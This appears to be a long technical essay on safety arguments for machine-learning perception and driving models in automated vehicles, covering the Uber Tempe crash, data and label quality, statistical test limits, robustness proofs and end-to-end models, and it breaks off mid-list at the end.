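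Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, treat the Uber crash as a systemic failure, in which weak state oversight and poor safety management exposed the public to an inadequate system. For instance, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier. They describe the software's weaknesses and the operator's behaviour as partly emergent. That seems generous to Uber, because its training course already covered the hazard and the NTSB lists inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

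Uber later changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and brake without the earlier delay. It also turned Volvo's system back on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because that software also correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, the simulation cannot show whether better rules alone would have saved her.

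### Two areas with the same risk

Tempe involved a common situation that nobody had specified. Rare situations cause a different problem. Suppose a motorway and a city centre each produce one hazardous situation per 10,000 km. The motorway has 10 types of hazardous situation and the city centre has 100,000, and all types within each area are equally common. A test fleet that drives a million kilometres in each area meets about 100 hazardous situations in each.

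If the fleet can expect n encounters with a given type, the chance of never meeting that type is about e^(−n).

| After a million test kilometres | Motorway | City |
|---|---|---|
| Expected encounters with each type | 10 | 0.001 |
| Share of types seen at least once | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the next hazardous situation is of a new type | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Distance between hazardous situations if engineers fix every type seen | 220 million km | 10,010 km |

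In the city, engineers could fix about 100 separate problems and remove only a thousandth of the risk. Seeing 95% of the types of problem that occur there would take 3 billion km of driving.

A crash count works equally well in both areas because it needs only the total rate. Arguments built on a list, whether of hazards, test scenarios or kinds of training image, fail in the city. They would fail there for hand-written software too, which supports the view that traffic is the source of the doubt. But almost every hazardous situation in the city is new to the car, so its safety depends on how it responds to things its developers never considered. Engineers can work out those responses more easily from conventional code than from a neural network.

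A team can at least find out which kind of area it is dealing with. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. On the motorway, almost every type turns up several times, whereas in the city there is about a 95% chance that no two of the 100 situations match. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides situations into types, which is again a matter of judgement.

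### Making the task smaller

The usual remedy is to restrict where the car drives. In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, Burton recommends narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) until a convincing safety argument is possible. He gives the example of Volvo's 2017 tests in Australia, where a system trained on large animals such as deer and elk could not handle kangaroos. Kangaroos are involved in 90% of Australian collisions between vehicles and animals, so the hazard was well known there, even if it was obscure in Sweden.

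Restricting where and how an automated vehicle drives makes it less useful. Burton and colleagues describe systems that work only on certain stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking. They also describe city services confined to areas with highly detailed maps. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

In the city example, suppose the developers restrict the vehicle to streets where only 1,000 of the 100,000 types of hazardous situation occur. Hazardous situations become 100 times rarer, but each remaining type is as rare as before, so a million test kilometres still reveal only 0.1% of the remaining types. The restriction therefore makes driving safer, but it strengthens a list-based argument only if 1,000 types are few enough for engineers to identify by analysis.

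Burton and Herd's idea of detecting every obstacle, instead of just pedestrians, reduces the number of types more directly. If 90,000 of the city's types differ only in what is standing in the road, the new requirement merges them into one type, which the fleet meets about 90 times in a million kilometres, and fixing it removes 90% of the risk.

The Tempe crash shows the weakness of this remedy. Uber's lidar detected an unknown object more than five seconds before impact, so the car arguably met an "any obstacle" requirement, but the software then assumed the object would stay where it was. If developers instead assume anything beside the lane might enter it, the car will keep slowing down for bins and parked scooters.

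### Describing and modelling the street

Other remedies keep the task and improve the description of its surroundings. ISO 34503, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites as a 2023 standard on test scenarios, gives developers a common structure for an ODD. It covers scenery such as junctions, environmental conditions such as rain, and dynamic elements such as other road users. OpenODD, a project of the standards body ASAM, aims to make such descriptions machine-readable. Structured descriptions suit the approach of Nolte and colleagues well, because engineers can turn each listed element into a label that the training data must contain.

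A list of driving conditions does not identify which combinations are dangerous, and twenty attributes with five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations. Uber had set limits on speed, road type and weather for its tests in Tempe. A pedestrian on a dry city road at night was within those limits, and a clearer description of the limits would not have supplied the missing rule about pedestrians crossing the road.

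The causal models that Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti recommend are meant to handle combinations of conditions. A structural causal model expresses each quantity as a function of its direct causes and some random variation. For example, darkness and dark clothing reduce contrast, and low contrast shortens the distance at which a camera detects someone. That distance and the car's speed determine whether the car can stop in time. Engineers can change one cause in the model, such as the street lighting, and calculate the result for combinations they have never tested.

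The gain could be very large. Suppose the city's 100,000 types are all the combinations of five causes with ten possible values each. The 100 hazardous situations from a million kilometres will almost certainly include all 50 individual values, and about 63% of the 1,000 possible pairs. If the causes act separately or in pairs, the team has seen much of what it needs, even though it has met only 0.1% of the types. If the danger comes from particular combinations of all five, the model helps much less.

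A causal model, like BMW's diagram, cannot account for a cause that nobody included. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) applies this to world models, which machines use to predict the consequences of their actions. Better-calibrated probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. Uber's software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and adjusting the probabilities of its existing goals would not have added that one. The paper recommends checking a model's assumptions against current evidence while the machine runs, and gathering more information or holding back when the evidence no longer supports them. In Tempe, the software changed its classification of an object several times in four seconds, which would have been a good reason to slow down.

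## When training and test data are enough

A pedestrian detector learns from labelled images, however well engineers can describe the street. If the training and test images share a gap, such as the missing reflective clothing in the earlier example, the test cannot reveal it.

### Relevance, coverage, balance and independence

AMLAS (Paterson et al.) calls for data that is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and for a final test set that had no influence on the model.

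Data are relevant if they resemble what the car's own camera will record where it will drive. The developers in the stop-sign example used images from a different camera and argued that it had the same resolution and comparable performance. That argument covers only the properties they compared, and other differences, such as a tinted windscreen or a lens mounted half a metre higher, could still change the images.

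Complete data cover the whole ODD, including every known triggering condition. The usual evidence is a table that records conditions such as rain, fog and glare in each image, so that anyone can count the empty cells. A team can fill every cell and still have no images of roadworkers in reflective strips if the table has no column for clothing. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), a standard on test scenarios, adds criteria for judging test cases, such as how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is. These criteria help a team decide what to test first, but people still have to think of the scenarios.

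Balance usually means having enough examples of each class. Paterson and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of every road sign, but found too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife. They merged those signs into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs. This balanced the classes, but the resulting detector can't tell one animal warning from another. A data set with balanced classes can also be unbalanced within a class, for example if it contains a million pedestrians but hardly any wheelchair users.

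Test data can easily lose its independence by accident. Video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a team that assigns frames at random to training and testing puts near-copies in both. Borg and colleagues avoided this in SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking function, by keeping each video sequence in a single set. They also gave the final verification to engineers from a company that had not developed the network. Test data can also gradually become less independent when a team tests a model, adjusts it and tests it again on the same images.

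### Wrong and missing labels

The evidence that labels are accurate typically consists of labeller training and spot checks. Two recent studies suggest that these measures leave many errors in well-known data sets.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a public collection of driving images. Several people first drew boxes around every human they could find. Then at least 11 people answered simple questions about each box, such as whether it contained a real human and what that person was doing. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed, and the best software for finding label errors still overlooked up to 66% of them. Annotators needed nearly four minutes per box with these checks, compared with 44 seconds to draw a single box without them. At the slower rate, a million pedestrians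 would take about 63,000 hours.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the check to cars, cyclists and other objects, and to three more collections. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI and by 5% in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. The KITTI figure overstates the labelling errors, because the original labellers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. For objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with at least 80% agreement, the missing labels come to 2.4% in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Expert reviewers found that the new labels still omitted 11.6% of the visible objects in KITTI.

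Correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but mostly left their ranking the same. Flawed labels may therefore be good enough for choosing the best detector, but a safety case needs the actual miss rate. If a person has no label and the detector also misses them, the test records no error. Small and half-hidden people are hard for both labellers and detectors to spot, so the test probably leaves out a disproportionate share of the misses.

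### How many examples a model needs

Learning theory offers an answer to the question of how many examples are enough, in the form of sample complexity. Suppose a training procedure picks one of H possible models, and its choice makes no error on m training images. A model that errs on more than a share ε of all images would get through m independent images without an error with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is slightly below e^(−εm). Any of the H models could have been lucky in this way, so the chance that at least one bad model gets through is at most H × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, the developers need:

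m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

A more flexible type of model has more ways to fit the training images by luck, so it needs more of them. For large networks, the formula gives impractically large numbers. SMIRK's trained network is a file of about 14 megabytes, so there are roughly 2^112,000,000 possible files of that size, and guaranteeing an error rate below 1% would take about 8 billion training images. Borg and colleagues used around 110,000. Their network performed well anyway, because training doesn't pick a file at random from all the possible ones, and the formula doesn't account for that.

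Testing on separate images requires far less data. If the developers fix the model before they look at the test set, H is 1, and at 95% confidence the formula reduces to the 3 ÷ p rule for driving records. About 300 images without an error are then enough to show an error rate below 1%, however large the network is. But if a team tries 1,000 candidate networks on the same test set and keeps the best one, H is 1,000 and the team needs more than three times as many images.

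Both versions also need independent images from the mix of situations the car will encounter, and road data rarely meet this requirement. Companies record wherever and whenever their test cars are driving, and a million frames may contain only a few thousand separate scenes.

### Forty wheelchair users

Suppose a team tests the city pedestrian detector on 40,000 images, of which 40 show wheelchair users, and the detector finds all 40. A detector that misses a share p of wheelchair users would find 40 out of 40 with probability (1 − p)^40. To find the highest miss rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 0.05:

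p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

The detector might therefore miss one wheelchair user in 14, even though it missed none in the test. The other 39,960 images don't help unless the team has reason to think the detector works as well on wheelchair users as on other people.

| Wheelchair users in the test, none missed | Miss rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
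| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The top row matters if the 40 images show only five different people. The detector may respond similarly to every image of the same person, in which case the test has closer to five independent results than 40.

A careful team would look at many groups, such as people with prams, people on crutches and children in costumes. If it checks 50 groups at 95% confidence each, it should expect two or three of the limits to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 50 at once, it can require 99.9% confidence for each. At that level, a group with no misses in 40 images could still have a miss rate as high as 16%.

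### What SMIRK's tests found, group by group

Borg and colleagues published the counts for SMIRK in enough detail to apply this kind of check to a complete safety case. SMIRK uses radar to find objects that the car would hit within four seconds, then uses a network to identify from the camera image whether the object is a person. Besides the limits on accuracy and misses described earlier, the requirements allow one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres and a position error of 50 centimetres. The detector has to process ten images a second and work for upright people of any size and appearance.

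Each of the eight figures in the simulator's catalogue appeared in 616 scenarios. In most, the figure crossed the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the rest, it walked along the road. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road. The team chose the proportions of men, women and children to resemble those among pedestrians killed in Sweden, but included more women to reduce bias.

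The network is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf detector with about 7.5 million parameters. The team trained it on images of a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, a businessman and some cylinders. The safety cage, which rejects out-of-distribution inputs, uses a second network that compresses the image of a detected object and then reconstructs it. This network reconstructs familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects any detection whose reconstruction error is too high.

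For the final verification, the engineers used 208,884 images with three figures that were new to both networks: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The last row of the table overlaps with the others.

| Group | Misses without the filter | Misses with the filter | Miss rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
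| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 6.4% |
| Anyone at the edge of the image | 165 | 226 | 22% |

Most of the failures to detect the child were at more than 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. The construction worker is the more worrying case. Without the filter, SMIRK produced twice as many false detections as its requirements allow. The filter fixed this by rejecting every geometric shape, but it also rejected the worker in more than 2,500 images, probably because of his clothes.

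Borg and colleagues tested the requirements separately for children, whom they regarded as the most difficult group, and the detector passed. Their counts imply that it would have failed for the worker. Within 50 metres, it missed the three figures 2,927 times in total. The child accounts for 249 of those misses and the woman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. Each figure appears in about 30,000 images at that range, so the detector missed the worker between 8% and 9% of the time, above the 7% limit. The average miss rate over all three figures is 3.2%, well within the limit.

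The requirement on repeated misses is also inconsistent with the limit used to judge the results. As written, it allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results are judged against a limit of 3%. With the filter on, 2.3% of sequences have more than one miss, which is within the 3% limit but above the 1% in the requirement.

Tests of the whole braking function went better. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The team picked these scenarios from 2,430 combinations of six variables and describes them as covering every pair of values, but 25 scenarios can't cover the 30 pairs formed by six appearances and five walking directions. For example, the construction worker never walks straight towards or away from the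 car. He appears in four scenarios, and four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

Outsiders can find these problems only because Borg and colleagues published everything, which few companies do. A larger problem is that the 208,884 images show only three figures, so they are a sample of three when it comes to pedestrians' appearance. If each figure counts as one random draw from all the ways a pedestrian can look, three successes would still be consistent with failure on up to 63% of appearances. The catalogue has one child and no wheelchair user, and none of the evidence comes from a real camera.

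### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

In the earlier rainy-night example, weighting each miss rate by how often its situation occurs on the street corrected a misleading average. Reliability engineers call a list of such situations and their frequencies an operational profile. It is a practical version of P_ODD, with the inputs grouped into classes.

With a profile, a team can test as many difficult cases as it likes and weight the results afterwards, which can make the estimate more precise. In the rainy-night example, the weighted miss rate of 2.25% had a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, mainly because only 100 of the 10,000 images came from rainy nights. If the team had taken about 3,800 images in daylight, 3,000 on dry nights and 3,200 on rainy nights, the standard error would have been 0.10 points.

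The profile is often guesswork. If rainy nights made up 12% of encounters instead of 8%, and daylight correspondingly less, the failure rate would be 3.0%, and more testing would not reveal the mistake. Failures on rare groups also barely change the weighted rate. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, missing every one of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. A safety case therefore needs separate limits for such groups as well as a limit on the overall rate.

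### Putting data quality into the calculation

Many safety cases quantify test results but discuss bad labels and operation outside the intended conditions only in words. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines all three in one calculation.

In their example, a car may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without warning the rest of the system, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. They test the detector on 100,000 images from German roads, each with a stop sign. If the data are perfect and the car never leaves Germany, the detector passes with fewer than 149 misses. This is stricter than 200 misses, or 0.2% of the images, to allow for chance in the sample.

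The full calculation gives an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe output:

(t + f) × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here t is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, f is the share of wrong labels, and o is the share of use outside the intended scope, for instance when the car has crossed into France or the signs have a new design. While driving, the system detects at least a share d of its own misses and a share g of the out-of-scope situations.

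Kläs and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions where they have no data. They count every out-of-scope input as a failure because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope. They also assume that every wrong label hides a miss. The next table adds their example values one at a time.

| Added to the calculation | Highest t allowed with perfect labels | Highest t allowed with 0.1% wrong labels |
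|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of use is out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| The system recognises at least 30% of its misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS detects most driving abroad | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With testing alone, one wrong label in 1,000 lowers the permitted number of misses from under 149 to under 64. Out-of-scope use lowers it further, to about 25. A developer can reverse part of this reduction by adding warnings, but has to measure how well they work. The 30% figure for warnings comes from a test in which the system recognised 85 of about 200 misses, or 43%, and is set lower to allow for chance.

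This is clearly better than a safety case that mentions label errors and then ignores them, because poor data now make the target harder to reach. It also shows how demanding the target is. Even on the strict count, 2.4% of labels in KITTI are missing, which is 12 times the allowance for missed stop signs. With labels of that quality, and on the pessimistic assumption that every label error conceals a miss, the detector would fail even if it found every labelled object. Developers would have to improve the labels or find out how many of the errors do conceal a miss, which leads to methods for correcting a detector's measured recall.

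Two of the inputs to the calculation remain weak. The share of out-of-scope use depends partly on expert judgement, and Kläs and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify a figure for how well the more advanced methods recognise unfamiliar data. They recommend using these methods without counting their benefit in the calculation. The SMIRK tests support their caution, because the filter rejected a construction worker as well as all the shapes. The calculation also doesn't yet cover biased or incomplete data, so it would not detect a shortage of wheelchair users in the data.

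### Filling the gaps with simulated data

A simulator could supply the missing wheelchair users, perfectly labelled, and the 2,995 images needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% would be easy to generate. But these images would only show how well the detector finds simulated wheelchair users. The developer would still have to argue that the network responds similarly enough to real ones for the result to apply to them.

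Borg and colleagues describe several ways a simulator can mislead. Nothing appears in the scene unless someone puts it there, so their training images initially contained very few objects other than people. The network learned to distinguish people from simple shapes only after they added cylinders to those images. All the simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

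On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published the first international method for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough for this purpose, a specification called ISO/PAS 34506. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November that the specification covers how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the results to support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests, but they still have to meet the regulation's own requirements.

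The specification applies to open-loop tests, in which the system processes fixed inputs, and to closed-loop tests, in which its actions affect what happens next. SMIRK went through both kinds. According to an earlier ISO abstract, the methods can connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to the simulation. The published scope (ISO, 2026) excludes validating individual simulation models, such as sensor models, and evaluating the driving system's performance. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that a simulated camera shows a wheelchair user as a real camera would.

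One way to check the simulator is to photograph real wheelchair users, recreate each scene in the simulator and compare the detector's results. To show with 95% confidence that the results differ in at most 1% of such pairs, the developer needs 299 pairs without a disagreement. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% directly would take the same number of real images. Simulation saves real images only if the developer can check the simulator on ordinary pedestrians and justify extending the result to people in wheelchairs.

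## Whether the type of AI technique changes what can be argued

Good data can support a safety case only through the model trained on it, and engineers can find out much more about some models than others. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, separate the difficulties that come from the task, which any technique would face, from those that come from the technique. They note that simple statistical models and deep neural networks differ in how explainable and predictable their results are, and may also differ greatly in accuracy. A model chosen for its transparency may therefore make more mistakes.

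### A classifier that engineers could inspect

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, a paper by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues from the Fraunhofer institute and Porsche, describes the chassis-control function mentioned earlier. Microphones in the wheel housings pick up tyre noise, and a classifier uses it to determine whether the road is dry. The car then adjusts parts such as the suspension or spoiler based on the result.

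In an earlier version, the classifier had so little influence that ordinary quality management was enough. The developers then wanted the car to rely on it more, which brought a safety requirement at ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four levels of rigour in ISO 26262. Under this requirement, the classifier must not report "dry" when the road is not dry. Reporting a dry road as not dry only makes the car too cautious.

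The classifier uses a form of generalised learning vector quantisation. Software turns each sound into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Training then places prototypes, or typical points, for "dry" and "not dry". In the standard method, each training recording x gets a score:

μ(x) = (d_same − d_other) ÷ (d_same + d_other)

Here d_same is the distance to the nearest prototype of the recording's own class, and d_other is the distance to the nearest prototype of the other class. A dry recording with d_same = 1 and d_other = 3 scores (1 − 3) ÷ (1 + 3) = −0.5. Training moves the prototypes to make these scores as low as possible.

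On the road, the classifier shifts the dry prototype slightly to suit the driving situation. It reports "dry" only if the new sound is within a set distance of the shifted prototype.

The prototypes have the same form as the processed sounds, so acoustics experts could judge whether they were plausible. As long as a prototype stays still, a point's distance from it cannot change by more than the point moves, which rules out sudden jumps. If the threshold is 2 and a wet road produces a point at distance 3.5, a disturbance must move the point by at least 1.5 to produce the answer "dry". This limit applies to every possible sound, including sounds that nobody has recorded. Burton and colleagues report that this smooth behaviour let them do far fewer field tests.

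The geometry can't show that wet roads never sound like dry ones, so the team listed the properties of tyres, road surfaces and the air or water around them that affect the sound. Even this small task had too many combinations to test, so experts cut the list, for example by testing only the largest and smallest tyres. Anomalies in road tests then showed the team where the list was incomplete.

With a single prototype for "dry", the classifier performed poorly on completely new road surfaces. Shifting that prototype sometimes moved it closer to the sounds of wet roads. The classifier's only measure of its uncertainty was the distance.

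Burton and colleagues found the resulting argument convincing because they understood the surroundings and could explain the classifier's behaviour. Part of the argument's strength did not depend on the technique, because "not dry" is always a safe answer and the system combines several microphones and successive samples before it reports "dry". The team did not settle what failure rate to require, and recommended that an outside party evaluate the argument.

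Tyre noise would be a good subject for a fair comparison of techniques. A team could train a deep network on the same recordings, write a second safety case and see which claims became weaker. Burton and colleagues expect a deep network's robustness to be harder to argue, but they did not test this.

The comparison would not help the city pedestrian detector much. A single prototype of a pedestrian would be a blur. Ten thousand prototypes might cover more of the ways people look, but nobody could usefully inspect them all. The tyre classifier is transparent in large part because its task is simple, so using the same technique for a harder task would not make the result as transparent.

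### What a proof of robustness covers

For a deep network, engineers can try to prove a similar property around one image at a time. A network is locally robust at an image if its answer stays the same whenever no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. A verification program searches for a proof or a counterexample, but may run out of time before it finds either.

A toy network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two internal units:

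a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

It reports a pedestrian if a − b is above zero. Here that difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it reports one.

If each input can change by up to 0.1, unit a lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and unit b between 0 and 0.4. A quick method subtracts the highest b from the lowest a, gets 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and cannot rule out a missed pedestrian. But these two values cannot occur together, because the lowest a needs a low x₁ and the highest b needs a high x₁. An exact method uses the fact that neither unit switches off in this range, so a − b equals 2x₂ − 0.5. That never falls below 0.1, so the network is robust to changes of up to 0.1. It is not robust to changes of 0.2, because the inputs 0.8 and 0.2 give −0.1.

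Exact methods can require a lot of computation because they may have to consider every combination of units being on or off. With 50 such units there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good programs skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Paterson and colleagues (2025) reported that the methods did not scale to many industrial networks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of driving models, still lists runtime safety assurance as an open problem.

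Another method, randomised smoothing, works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer comes up with probability of at least p, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, R is about 0.58. R limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If the change is spread evenly over the six million numbers in a high-definition frame, each can change by about 0.0002, or a seventeenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Showing that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes nearly 700 noisy copies of the frame, even if the answer is the same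 for all of them.

A cloud passing over the sun or a reflective jacket changes the pixels by far more than the small changes a robustness proof covers. The proof also establishes only that the network's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, it will miss the same pedestrian in all the nearly identical images covered by the proof.

Such proofs are still good evidence that slight sensor noise won't make a detection flicker, but only on the frames the team checked. Each proof covers only the images very close to one frame, so even 10,000 proofs don't cover every image, whereas the tyre classifier's guarantee covers every sound.

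### What calibration and explanations add

A calibrated detector's confidence scores match how often it is right. The planner can therefore slow the car for an object that is 50% likely to be a person, instead of waiting for a score close to 100%.

Calibration also takes little effort to improve. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the network's internal scores by a constant that engineers choose using separate images. A detection with confidence 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, so its score is the natural logarithm of 19, or 2.94. Dividing this score by 1.5 gives 1.96, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. This makes the network less overconfident without changing the order of the detections.

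A calibrated detector's confidence matches its accuracy only on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector reports 1,000 people with a confidence of 0.9 and is right about 900 of them, which is perfect calibration. In daylight it is right about 880 of 950, but on rainy nights it is right about only 20 of 50. The planner would then treat rainy-night detections as more than twice as reliable as they are. Calibration supports a claim about the detections the car makes, but it does little to support a claim about the people it misses, because they have no score to calibrate.

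Explanation methods are meant to show why a network produced its output. A common kind produces a heat map of the pixels that most affected it. If the map for a pedestrian highlights the zebra crossing under the person's feet, engineers know to test the detector on people who cross elsewhere. Heat maps are useful for finding triggering conditions, but they are weak evidence that the detector works, because a sensible-looking map for one image doesn't guarantee the same for the next. The tyre classifier's prototypes are a stronger kind of explanation because it classifies by measuring the distance to them.

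### When there is no detector to test

All of these methods assume a detector whose output someone can check. An end-to-end driving model may not have such a detector, because it learns to turn sensor input directly into a path or into steering and braking.

Guan and colleagues point out that the term covers very different designs. Early models turned a camera image into a steering angle. Many current ones still produce intermediate maps, objects or predictions, but their developers train all the parts together for the final driving task. The survey argues for joint training because a separate detector may optimise a score that has little to do with good driving, and may discard information the planner needs.

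Tesla gave up some transparency when it moved away from separate modules. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer them because they were "so much easier to debug", but found it really difficult to write human values into code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

The next table compares the evidence for a conventional pedestrian detector with the evidence for a model that outputs only a path.

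| Claim | With a separate detector | With only a path |
|---|---|---|
| The system finds people within 50 metres | Count missed people in labelled images | Count late or missing reactions |
| It locates them accurately | Compare boxes with measured positions | Measure how much room the car leaves |
| Sensors rarely fail together | Compare the objects each sensor finds | Run a complete driving model on each sensor and compare paths |
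| Engineers can find the cause of a failure | Check detection, tracking and planning in turn | Change the scene and run the model again |
| The data include enough wheelchair users | Count the labels | Count the labels, if anyone has added them |

In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Mariani (2023) lists performance measures for networks at the level of pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. The measures for single pixels and images cannot be applied to a model that outputs only a path.

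This makes testing less efficient. In the stopped-car example, Salay and colleagues needed only 1,546 labelled frames to show that they met their limit of one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches, because they knew how many misses the tracker would tolerate. With no detections to count, a team would need about 30,000 failure-free approaches to show the same rate at 95% confidence. But the larger test doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption that misses in successive frames are independent.

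Some designs keep an object list without giving up joint training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned internal signals but also produce explicit objects and road features. The car can use those outputs to check a planned path while driving. They restore only part of the evidence in the table, because the planner also receives the internal signals, and even a perfect object list does not prove that the planner used it.

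Waymo's large models are too big to run in a car, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them, a process called distillation. Tests of a large model are therefore only indirect evidence about the smaller model that drives the car. A separate layer checks each proposed path, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement non-negotiable. The same post describes the checking layer as AI-based too, so that layer needs its own safety argument.

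The British company Wayve uses a single network for the whole driving task, so its safety case can't be divided into perception and planning. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), which has a Wayve co-author, divides the argument by the company's work instead. It splits this work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and then into 15 stages. For each stage, the argument covers the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and how each has been measured. A complete case would have at least 150 parts.

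This is a thorough way to look for work that a company has forgotten. The parts of the argument that are worked through rely on evidence such as requirements documents, a score for the data set, and the CVs of the test staff. This evidence makes it more likely that the company tested its car properly, but a competent test manager can still release a car that fails to detect wheelchair users. The claim that the car will stop for them needs to be supported by results from driving.

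### A safety case for a model that takes instructions

Vision-language-action models are driving models that also read and write text. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents one that drives in the CARLA simulator using a single camera. The model takes an image, the car's speed and directions to the destination, writes a short comment about what the car should do and why, and then outputs points along a path. Ordinary control software turns these points into steering and acceleration. The developers trained the model on 3.1 million samples from a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data. They didn't train it to output a list of objects.

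One could ask the model questions about the scene instead of using an object list. Its answers to a deliberately hard set of questions scored 58 out of 100 when graded by a language model. But Renz and colleagues warn that a model's answers may have no connection with its driving, so it could answer that a traffic light is red and accelerate anyway.

An experiment in the SimLingo paper also gives a reason to be careful with the comments. The model completed 67% of test routes without an infraction when it wrote a comment first and 65% when it did not, a difference small enough to be chance. If the car drives about equally well without the comment, the comment is poor evidence of why it braked.

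The developers trained the model to connect words with actions by giving it several instructions for the same scene, each with a matching path. This raised its success rate at following instructions from under 30% to 73%. Some of the instructions were dangerous, such as driving into an object, and the model should refuse those in normal operation.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build a partial safety case around that ability in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. They list nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection, and ask what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also extend the usual hazard analysis to cover safe instructions and their expected results. From this analysis they derive two reusable GSN templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones.

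The two templates cover dangerous instructions, a hazard that older safety cases had no reason to mention. But whether an instruction is dangerous depends on what is around the car. "Turn right" is safe on an empty street but dangerous with a cyclist alongside. The claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions therefore depends on another goal in the same safety case, that it processes the camera's information properly. SMIRK's developers could support a claim about camera processing with counts of missed pedestrians. No such count is available for SimLingo, and the templates deal only with instructions.

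The top goal is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in the simulator. Its driving results don't support that yet, since it failed on a third of the routes and passed only 53% of the give-way tests. Yu and colleagues present the work as a first step and leave for later the handling of ambiguous instructions, conflicts between the model's inputs, and uncertainty.

Waymo uses a vision-language model to give hints to a faster system that drives the car, for instance that it should avoid a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too poor at spatial reasoning to drive. If a hint fails to arrive, the car still has the faster system. The safety case then has to show that a wrong hint does no harm, which is a weaker claim, and easier to support, than that the vision-language model can drive.

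### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, gives engineers in all industries a common way to describe such differences. It sorts AI by how well existing methods can deal with it:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
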